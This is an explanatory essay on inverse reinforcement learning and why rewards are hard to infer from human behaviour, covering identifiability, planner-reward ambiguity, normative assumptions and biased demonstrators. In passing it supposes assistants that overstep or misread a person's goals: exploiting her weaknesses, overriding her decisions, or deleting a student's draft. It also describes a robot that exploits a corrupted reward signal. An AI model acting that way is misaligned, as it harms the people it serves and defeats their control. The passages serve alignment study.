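In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that happens to lie on the way. Adding walls can help us tell which is true. If the agent makes a detour through y, it must like y. If it settles at y when x is far enough away, we can use the distances to estimate roughly how much it likes y compared with x.

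If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, Amin and Singh's method needs about log(d/ε) experiments to find the rewards of d states, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to within ε. It first finds the best and worst states by offering the demonstrator choices between pairs. One experiment can pair each state in one half with a state in the other, so the number of candidates halves each time.

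The method then compares every other state with a gamble between the best and the worst. In the three-place example, B is best and C is worst. The experimenter lets the demonstrator either stay at A forever or accept a gamble that leads permanently to C with probability p and to B otherwise. With rewards (0, 1, −5), the demonstrator accepts if p is below 1/6 and refuses if it is above. Each answer halves the range of possible thresholds, so seven experiments locate it to within 1%, and the experimenter can test all the states at once.

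The noisy demonstrator gave us this kind of information without any gambles, because the frequency of each choice measured the difference in value. It also gave the scale of the reward in units of the noise, which an optimal demonstrator can never reveal, but we had to know α.

Few experimenters can send a person to C with probability exactly 1/6, so Amin and Singh also tested their approach in mazes of 10 × 10 squares, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best of 1,300 methods that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 points on average. For repeated experiments, they propose a greedy rule that chooses each new maze so that it rules out as many candidate rewards as possible in the worst case. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor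 more experiments than the best possible strategy.

### A long series of tasks

An assistant in daily use faces many tasks and can learn from corrections as it works. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh assume that the human's reward combines a task-specific part that the assistant knows, such as a reward for parking the car, with an unknown part that stays the same across tasks and might include courtesy towards other drivers. An assistant that knows only the first part may park the car correctly but block other drivers in.

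If the assistant can choose the tasks, it can measure the unknown part of the reward against the known part. Suppose it offers 4 points a step for staying at C, and the alternative is A, which is worth nothing. A demonstrator who loses 5 points a step at C will leave, but will stay if the offer is 6. By adjusting its offers, the assistant can keep halving the range of possible values for every place at the same time, so the number of demonstrations it needs depends only on the accuracy it wants and not on the number of places.

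Usually the assistant can't choose its tasks. In the second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The assistant proposes a policy for each, and the human demonstrates the right one only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The assistant keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every reward that is still possible, and it bases its proposals on the reward at the centre. After each correction it discards the half that the correction rules out and draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around what is left.

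Amin and colleagues prove that with d unknown numbers this method makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes. For three places with rewards between −1 and 1, one of them fixed at zero, and a tolerance ε of 0.1, the bound is 48 mistakes, however many tasks follow. They also prove that in the worst case any method makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

The guarantee doesn't require the assistant to identify the reward. If every task is the same, the assistant can copy the first correction every time and never learn anything about C. The guarantee is reassuring when mistakes do little harm and the user is there to correct them. But the theorem limits only the number of mistakes, not when they happen, so the assistant may still make one years later, on the day that B closes.

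### When actions have new consequences

So far, the reward has depended on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate also let it depend on the next state, which adds a second source of ambiguity, S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, we can add 100 points to the reward for reaching one and subtract 100 from the reward for reaching the other without changing the behaviour of a demonstrator who cares about the expected total.

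They prove that demonstrations from either a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator or one who follows the entropy model determine the reward up to exactly these two changes, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither change affects how policies compare in the original environment at the original discount factor. So if the noise model is right, all rewards that fit the demonstrations rank every policy in the same order, including the imperfect policies that an optimal demonstrator usually leaves unranked.

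As with an optimal demonstrator, the guarantee no longer holds when the learner uses the reward in a different environment. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, the maximum. They prove that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, two rewards that fit the original behaviour can differ by as much as 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the demonstrator's actions never affect which state comes next. Both results hold for any demonstrated behaviour.

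They illustrate the first result with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for any of these three moves, while another takes away 1 point for going straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point. If we reverse the signs for moves to the left, the two rewards are equivalent everywhere on the slippery grid. Once the ground dries, the agent always goes straight, so the first reward favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

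This is consistent with the result that two environments can identify the reward, because Cao and colleagues assume that an action in a given state earns the same expected reward in both environments. On the grid, an attempt to move right would have to earn the same expected reward on wet ground as on dry. That is generally false if the agent is rewarded for where it lands, and the equations then no longer apply. Whether two environments are enough therefore depends on whether the people we observe care about their actions or the results. In most cases, we expect them to care about both.

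### How bad the worst case is

These transfer results are worst cases, and the three-place example shows how extreme the misleading rewards may have to be. With a discount factor of 0.5, a potential of 10 at C was enough to send the learner there. If the discount factor falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, the potential must exceed 534 to do the same. The learner would then have to believe that the demonstrator earns more than 480 points for entering C and loses more than 53 for each extra step there, and fitting the demonstrations is not enough reason to take that hypothesis seriously.

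A preference for small rewards would exclude the reward with a potential of 10 at C. The sizes of its nine values add up to 57, compared with 18 for the true reward. A potential of −5 at C gives the smallest total of the three, 14.5. A learner that selects this reward wrongly infers that the demonstrator dislikes travelling to C and doesn't mind leaving it, but at a discount factor of 0.5 the learner still correctly goes to B.

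Skalse and Abate note that a learner that looks for a simple reward may find an accurate one with high probability if the true reward is probably simple, but they leave the details to future work. I would give this possibility more weight than the worst case when changes are small, but less when they are large, because even modest errors in the reward can then change the best policy.

 

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that a reward learned from one demonstrator transfers to any environment that is similar enough, provided that the reward depends only on state and action and its size is limited. The error depends on the quality of the fit, the difference between the environments and the range of rewards that the learner considers. The limit on size excludes potentials in the hundreds.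 In the three-place example, if every reward is between -20 and 20 points, the potential at C is at most 15 and misleads the learner only at discount factors below about 0.64.

### What limited data can recover

All the identification results for noisy demonstrators assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. Real observers estimate policies from a limited number of journeys, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition is then not enough.

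The counterexample has a good state, worth 1 point a step, and a bad state, worth nothing. In the first environment, the demonstrator lands in the bad state 75% of the time whatever they do. In the second, they land there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state makes staying there slightly more likely. The demonstrator has almost no influence over what happens, so they choose almost at random. The opposite reward, which subtracts a point for each step in the good state, fits this behaviour almost as well as the true one. Yet the rank condition holds however slight the demonstrator's influence is. In a third environment, where the learner can choose whether to stay in the good state, a learner with the opposite reward falls about 4.8 points short of the best policy.

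In a two-dimensional picture, each of two environments narrows the possible rewards down to a line, and the true reward is where the lines cross. A small error in either line moves the crossing point only a little if the lines cross at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are nearly parallel. The rank condition requires only that the lines are not exactly parallel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angle θ between them, using a many-dimensional version called a principal angle. They prove that a reward learned from two demonstrators transfers to every other environment with an error bound proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 2 makes this bound about 800 times larger.

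The experiments used a windy grid, with one demonstrator facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle. As the angle grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the actions switched. Each demonstrator supplied between a thousand and a million journeys, far more than most people would be willing to provide.

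The guarantees require even more. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of up to 1 point and an entropy weight of 1, two factors in the bound for the entropy model multiply to about two trillion, so the fit would have to be accurate to a tiny fraction of a point for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that these are sufficient conditions for the worst case, and the grid results suggest that learners can do much better in practice.

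The bounds also become weaker as the demonstrator becomes more reliable, because there is the least data about the outcomes the demonstrator most wants to avoid. With rewards (0, 1, −5) for the three places, a thousand trips include about three to C, which is enough to estimate its reward to within roughly 0.6 points. If C were worth −20, the demonstrator would go there about once in 230 million trips, and no realistic dataset could distinguish −20 from −50. Similarly, a thousand hours of careful driving may show precisely how a driver trades speed against comfort, but almost nothing about how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a parked car.

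## A demonstrator whose rationality is unknown

The identification results for noisy demonstrators assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Without that knowledge, even unlimited data can be consistent with every possible reward.

Suppose Nora sets her phone alarm for 7:00 every night and presses snooze until 7:30 every morning. She may want to get up at 7:00 but lack the willpower when the alarm rings. She may want to sleep until 7:30 but be too optimistic every evening about getting up earlier. Or she may enjoy dozing for half an hour and be making no mistake. A helpful assistant would put her phone out of reach if the problem is willpower, move the alarm to 7:30 if it is optimism, and change nothing if she likes to doze.

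In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, neither of which real observers have. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano considers even this version wide open. Suppose the table shows that Nora would buy an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand and makes her chase it. To conclude that she wants to get up, we have to assume that she buys things that help her get what she wants, which is part of what we are trying to find out.

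Machine learning researchers normally choose between models by their accuracy. All three explanations of Nora's mornings predict the same actions, so accuracy cannot show which is right. Even a perfectly accurate model of Nora would only let a machine imitate her. To do better than Nora by her own standards, an assistant must identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of the person's errors "the main affair".

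### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this problem by describing a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and the planner p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A perfectly rational person's planner returns the best policy for any reward. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

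If we place no restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy. Suppose someone claims that Nora's only goal is to use as much electricity as possible. We can define a planner that returns Nora's actual policy whatever reward we give it, and this planner combined with a reward for using electricity predicts everything she does. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it applies even when the observer knows the whole policy. Observing Nora in more environments, which can remove other kinds of ambiguity, doesn't help, because the planner can return whatever she does there too.

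The same gap appears if we try to calculate probabilities. The probability of observing a policy, given a reward, is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), the probability of each planner, the left-hand side has no value. The Boltzmann and entropy models fill the gap by giving all the probability to one planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

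They construct three pairs of a planner and a reward that fit any policy but give no information about what the person wants. The first combines a reward of zero with an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. The second combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes. The third combines a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with a reward of -1 for doing what the policy prescribes. The table applies these pairs to Nora.

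| Planner | Nora's reward | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: sets the alarm for 7:00 and snoozes, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for setting the alarm for 7:00 and 1 for snoozing, 0 for the alternatives | Keep her routine exactly as it is |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for setting the alarm for 7:00 and −1 for snoozing, 0 for the alternatives | Set the alarm for 7:30 and get her up as soon as it rings |

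Under the greedy pair, Nora is perfectly rational and always does exactly what she wants, while under the anti-greedy pair she gets everything wrong. Both contradict the ordinary view that she does some things well and others badly.

### Why the assistant can lose half of what is at stake

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that can't identify the reward also has no cautious policy that does reasonably well under every candidate reward. They use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

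Suppose the assistant controls Nora's alarm for ten mornings. She may gain 1 point for each morning she gets up at 7:00 and nothing for sleeping in, or the reverse. If the assistant wakes her at 7:00 on x mornings, its regret is 10 − x points in the first case and x points in the second. The two add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, and the worst possible regret is 10.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and over t steps the best policy earns M, the worst earns m and the assistant's policy earns G. If we replace the reward R with 1 − R, each policy's total becomes t minus its old total, so the best policy now earns t − m and the assistant's earns t − G. The assistant's regret is M − G under the original reward and G − m under the reversed one. These add up to M − m, the most that any policy could lose, so at least one of them must be at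 least half of M − m.

In the original theorem, a robot receives reward signals that an unknown fault may have corrupted. For every combination of true reward and fault, another combination, with the opposite reward and a different fault, produces the same signals. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that gets the maximum signal whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited its sensor, but the robot can't tell from its signals whether that happened or whether the shower signal is genuine and the signal for baking cakes is faulty. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the signals with the person's behaviour and the fault with the planner.

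The theorem allows every reward and every planner, and considers only the worst case. Under those conditions, observing Nora cannot improve the assistant's guarantee, because an assistant that ignores her and wakes her at 7:00 on five mornings out of ten already achieves the best possible one. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since allowing every kind of fault removes any connection between the signal and the true reward. In reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper argued that carrying the theorem over took little work and advised them to emphasise their points about simplicity.

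### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they generalise. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 can continue in infinitely many ways, but most people expect 16 because doubling is the simplest rule. People usually get around results like the one above by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. We might hope that this principle would also rule out the planner that ignores its reward.

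Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million digits of π have low complexity because a few lines of code can compute them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results can produce them. The measure depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct explanation of Nora. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to reasonable languages, in which a short program can perform basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward or putting a minus sign in front of both.

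They prove that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be, and then argue that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex.

For the proof, suppose that the shortest program for Nora's complete policy is a billion bits long. We can turn any compatible pair into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be more than 100 bits shorter than the policy's shortest program. We can also turn the policy into the indifferent pair by adding a zero reward and an instruction to ignore it. If that also takes 100 bits, the indifferent pair is within 200 bits of the simplest compatible pair. Similar constructions work for the other two.

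Two hundred bits is small compared with a billion, but the difference matters if we use simplicity to set prior probabilities. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so a 200-bit difference gives odds of about 10⁶⁰ to 1. If the reasonable pair happened to be the simplest, it could still be far more probable than the degenerate ones under Occam's razor. The proof therefore leaves the result open until we know how complex the reasonable pair is.

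Other measures of simplicity don't remove the degenerate pairs. Penalising slow programs would count against the greedy pair, because computing its reward means running Nora's policy again for every action she might take, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex doesn't help either, because we could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy one in the rest. Nora might then want nothing in the evening and want to snooze in the morning.

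### A person and her exact opposite

One of their results doesn't depend on how complex the reasonable pair is. For any planner p and reward R, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward it is given and then acts as p would. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel. If Nora wants to get up at 7:00 but has too little willpower, the negated pair describes someone who hates getting up at 7:00 and pursues what she hates, but has too little willpower to succeed.

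Reversing a pair takes only a few bits, and so does reversing it back, so a pair and its reverse are about equally complex. They may not differ in complexity at all, since a program that maximises pleasure need not be shorter than one that minimises displeasure. Any remaining difference probably reflects the programming language more than Nora. Yet an assistant that chose the wrong pair would try to give her the worst life it could.

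This result is solid, but we can deal with it by assuming only that people pursue what they want more often than they avoid it, which hardly anyone would dispute. With that assumption, we still can't tell whether Nora lacks willpower or likes to doze, because she pursues what she wants under both explanations.

### Is the reasonable explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann call an explanation reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They give three arguments that such an explanation must be complex, and describe them as mostly qualitative.

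The main argument is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. From the planner and the reward, we can calculate how far the person falls short of the best policy in every situation. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the person falls short either never or by the same amount at every step. A reasonable pair gives a much more detailed result. For example, a well-known experiment studied anchoring, which is the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement, and found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

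They also argue that behaviour alone doesn't determine what counts as reasonable. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation of Nora would therefore also contain information about the culture and personality of whoever produced it. Finally, people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

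One critic of the paper replies that these arguments would also make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining starting conditions with laws. They could instead combine empty starting conditions with the law "exactly these events happen", or put the entire history into the starting conditions and add a law that does nothing. We can build both explanations from the history itself, so they are nearly as simple as the simplest one. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that the history lacks, and physicists are still looking for them.

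The critic's more precise objection is that Armstrong and Mindermann show only that the reasonable pair is complex, when they need it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. The two might be nearly the same. A program that computes a million digits of π contains a formula that we could not read off the digits, but it may be the shortest way to produce them. Similarly, the shortest program for Nora's behaviour might contain her desires and her weaknesses as separate parts. The indifferent pair would then have to contain these parts plus an instruction to ignore the reward, and Occam's razor would favour the reasonable pair.

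Armstrong answers the comparison with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. A theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts is absurdly complicated, but an engineer could use it without ever making a mistake. Explanations of a person that make identical predictions, however, can lead to very different results once a machine maximises the reward. In an example from a commenter on the post, a machine reasons that people would be happy and want more heroin if they tried it, and infers that they want heroin and abstain by mistake.

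This answer works for the angels, but not for the law "exactly these events happen". If the moon had been half as heavy, the angel theory predicts the same tides as general relativity, while under that law the tides would not have changed. Physicists need to separate laws from starting conditions to answer such questions, just as an assistant needs to separate planners from rewards.

Another participant in the debate accepts this parallel but expects the two cases to differ. Physics probably works by simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting conditions, but it would be astonishing if people had a reward in their heads that drove everything they did. Physicists can also watch the same law act on many different starting conditions, whereas we only see Nora's planner applied to Nora's reward. Paying her £50 to get up at 7:00 is perhaps the closest we can come to changing the reward,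 but we learn about her planner from this only if we assume that she wants the money.

The claim that the reasonable pair is more complex is therefore still a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann call it. I think it is probably true of people, but mainly for the reason the other participant gives. If the shortest program for Nora's behaviour were a simulation of her neurons, with no separate part for what she wants, the simplest planner-reward pair would be that simulation with a meaningless reward attached. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a complicated mess of interacting processes, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that human behaviour approximately maximises any reward at all. If that is right, Occam's razor fails because there is no true pair to find, and we have to decide what to count as Nora's reward.

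### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge each other's desires and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. In an example from *Humans interpreting humans*, someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy.

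One such assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. If Nora says every morning that she wishes she had got up at 7:00, this assumption favours the explanation that she lacks willpower.

Armstrong describes a simpler case in which someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Without further assumptions, they may prefer either. If we assume their regret is accurate, they prefer the sword, but they could still be completely anti-rational: they could want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail to lie. If they can also influence which gift they receive, and in many versions of the experiment they try to get the sword and then say they are glad to have it, the simplest remaining explanation is that they are rational. Occam's razor becomes useful once the assumption about regret has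 ruled out some of the other explanations.

The assumption has exceptions. Someone who has received an iPhone from a beloved relative may claim to be delighted even if they would have preferred the sword. We could list the situations in which we should believe people, but a long list makes the assumption complicated again, and we would need a reason to accept each item.

A second *Normative assumptions* post shows how much these judgements depend on context. Suppose a buyer offers more for a product after hearing a high random number. Nearly everyone would call this a bias. If the buyer offers more because the seller complimented them, the case is less clear. If the exchange is also broadcast to the world, paying more seems perfectly rational. The buyer's offer changes in the same way each time, but people consider public praise highly relevant to what someone wants and random numbers irrelevant.

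Even a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone poorer and otherwise back where they started, doesn't prove they are irrational. A commenter on the post points out that the person might enjoy making the trades. We dismiss this possibility because of our beliefs about what people care about.

### Evidence from outside behaviour

Asking the person does not independently test a normative assumption, because speech is also behaviour. The complete policy already includes everything Nora would say in answer to any question. The indifferent planner produces her confession that she lacks willpower just as it produces the snoozing. We could train a system to recognise lies and self-deception, but we would then be relying on the judgement of whoever labelled the examples.

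One could also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. She would call in either case, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

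If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. The code would give us evidence that her action doesn't, but only if we knew that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that, and neurons have no such labels. In a discussion of a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not be enough without a further rule for translating its state into beliefs, preferences and biases.

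Evolution could serve as a neutral standard of rationality, since it explains why brains work as they do, but it would probably give an assistant the wrong goal. Some researchers reinterpret apparent biases as efficient uses of limited thinking time in the environments our ancestors lived in. Christiano notes that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which few people would want an assistant to maximise for them.

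In Armstrong's view, normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward, so no observation can show that they are correct. The test is whether they give a definition we accept on reflection. This may make evidence seem less useful than it is. Suppose neuroscientists found a pattern of brain activity that accompanies regret when people have nothing to gain by pretending. If Nora showed the same pattern every morning, the willpower explanation would become more credible to anyone who already trusts sincere regret. The finding would not persuade someone who rejects regret as a guide, but most people accept it to some extent. Evidence can therefore settle many practical disagreements between people who share a few basic assumptions. It probably cannot settle disagreements about the Allais paradox, because thoughtful people differ there on what rationality requires.

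An assistant with no such assumptions may harm Nora as well as misunderstand her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system that mistakes irrational behaviour for a value may optimise for it. The assistant might, for example, make it easier for Nora to snooze her alarm. They add that a system that correctly learns people's weaknesses is also dangerous, because it can exploit them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even an assistant with the right reward can earn more of it by taking the decision away from Nora if she is bad at getting what she wants. Nora may object, but the pair (p, R) gives her objection no weight unless the reward includes her wish to decide for herself.

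Christiano sees much less difficulty in narrow domains, where people behave approximately rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Most drivers, for example, choose sensible routes and occasionally miss a turning. He expects such a model to fail for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where nobody can write down a simple list of the mistakes people make.

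## Demonstrators with systematic biases and the cost of modelling them wrongly

A learner can misread a demonstrator whose mistakes follow a pattern. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) illustrate this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with Alice, who sets out for lunch on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Her route is a mistake whether she prefers the donuts or the cafe. If she wanted donuts all along, she should have gone to another branch of the same chain that was closer to her starting point, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

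A learner that assumes noisy rationality can only explain mistakes as random, so if Alice goes into the donut shop most days, it infers that she likes donuts best. An assistant with that reward would take her straight to the nearer branch of the donut shop. Most people would guess that she wanted to go to the cafe but gave in to temptation.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues model temptation by replacing the constant discount factor with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k = 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts for only $55, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 they change their mind and take the $100, a reversal that a constant discount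 factor never produces.

Suppose Alice values donuts at 6 points and the cafe at 11, and k = 1 per minute. The cafe is seven minutes away. One donut shop is five minutes away, on the way to the cafe, and another branch is four minutes away in a different direction.

| | Value at the start | Value one minute from the donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut branch | 6/5 = 1.2 | – |
| Donut shop on the way | 6/6 = 1.0 | 6/2 = 3.0 |
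| Cafe | 11/8 = 1.4 | 11/4 = 2.75 |

Alice sets off for the cafe but changes her mind at the last minute. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she expects to stick to her plan. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, meaning that she foresees the temptation. If a route that avoids the donut shop takes eight minutes, it is worth 11/9, or about 1.22 points, to Beth. That is slightly more than the nearer branch is worth to her, so she takes the longer route.

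Given k and the value of the donuts, a learner can work backwards from Alice's choices. It can infer that the cafe is worth more than 9.6 points because she set off for it, and less than 12 because she gave in. Evans and colleagues' program isn't given these values. It starts with a range of possible rewards, beliefs, noise levels and degrees of impatience, and computes how probable each combination is given the observed walk. For Alice, it infers that either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the cafe somewhat better than donuts.

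False beliefs could also explain these routes. Beth's longer route passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and she didn't know, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe. Alice may not have known about the nearer donut branch. One walk is rarely enough to decide between such explanations, but the program can consider several and give each a probability.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who went to a donut shop twice and to the cafe once, by Beth's route. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the walk to the cafe as noise. Their model, which includes temptation, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. When they showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 points, so people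 may have been evenly split, but many clearly did more than count visits.

In another experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker liked the cafe rated several explanations of a single walk. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Another 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds were also the three that the program rated highest, but temptation ranked below false beliefs and simple preferences in both the people's answers and the program's ratings.

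These experiments show that the program interprets behaviour much as people do. They can't show that these interpretations are right, because Alice and Beth exist only as paths on a grid and have no real preferences to check against. One of Evans and colleagues' priorities for further work is to find a better standard than human judgement.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Standard IRL can cope with many mistakes if they are random. Suppose Alice is noisily rational with β = 1, and the cafe is worth one point more to her than the donuts. At the turning, she chooses the cafe 73% of the time. After ten visits, a learner's estimate of this difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The margin falls to 0.14 after a thousand visits, because her slips occur about as often as the model predicts.

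Now suppose she has the same noise but discounts hyperbolically, so that at the turning the donuts seem worth 3 points and the cafe 2.75. She chooses donuts on 56% of visits. A learner that doesn't allow for discounting infers that donuts are better by a quarter of a point, although the cafe is really worth 5 points more. Observing more visits only makes it more certain of the wrong answer. Standard IRL needs demonstrators who are close to optimal apart from noise, because a learner can mistake a consistent error for a preference. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model may correctly predict when this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

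Knowing that a demonstrator makes mistakes isn't enough to correct for them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long tasks take, so the student probably wanted to finish earlier. But if we know only that the student makes mistakes, they might equally have overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can do it again.

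Some repeated errors don't fit any plausible reward. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. They gave a standard IRL method the true penalties for hitting cones and parked cars, and let it fit the noise, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between the cones. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best-fitting IRL driver crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. A method that modelled attention could estimate such biases from about 12 minutes of simulated driving.

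Behaviour can also look biased because the records are incomplete. A doctor in intensive care may choose a treatment partly because of how the patient looks, which the database doesn't record. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that standard IRL can then learn a misleading reward. They developed a method to estimate how much information might be missing and applied it to real intensive-care data.

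### Learning the bias along with the reward

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planner from data. They needed assumptions because any reward can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

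The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and returned a policy, using steps that imitate the usual calculation of values. The same training method could fit the demonstrator's behaviour by adjusting the network, the reward, or both at once.

The tasks were mazes of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. When rewards were known for some mazes, the learner trained its network on those 7,000 and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, it first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together on 8,000 demonstrations. The demonstrators were also simulated. Some were optimal, some discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. There were twelve kinds in all, counting versions with and without Boltzmann noise.

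Shah and colleagues had an agent plan perfectly with the inferred reward, then measured the percentage of the maximum true reward it earned. The last column of the table shows results from replacing the network with an exact planning calculation that does not account for the demonstrator's noise.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
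|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Naive discounter | 86 | 74 | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Short-sighted | 83 | 77 | 81 | 83 | 88 |
| Boltzmann | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
| Average of all twelve | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

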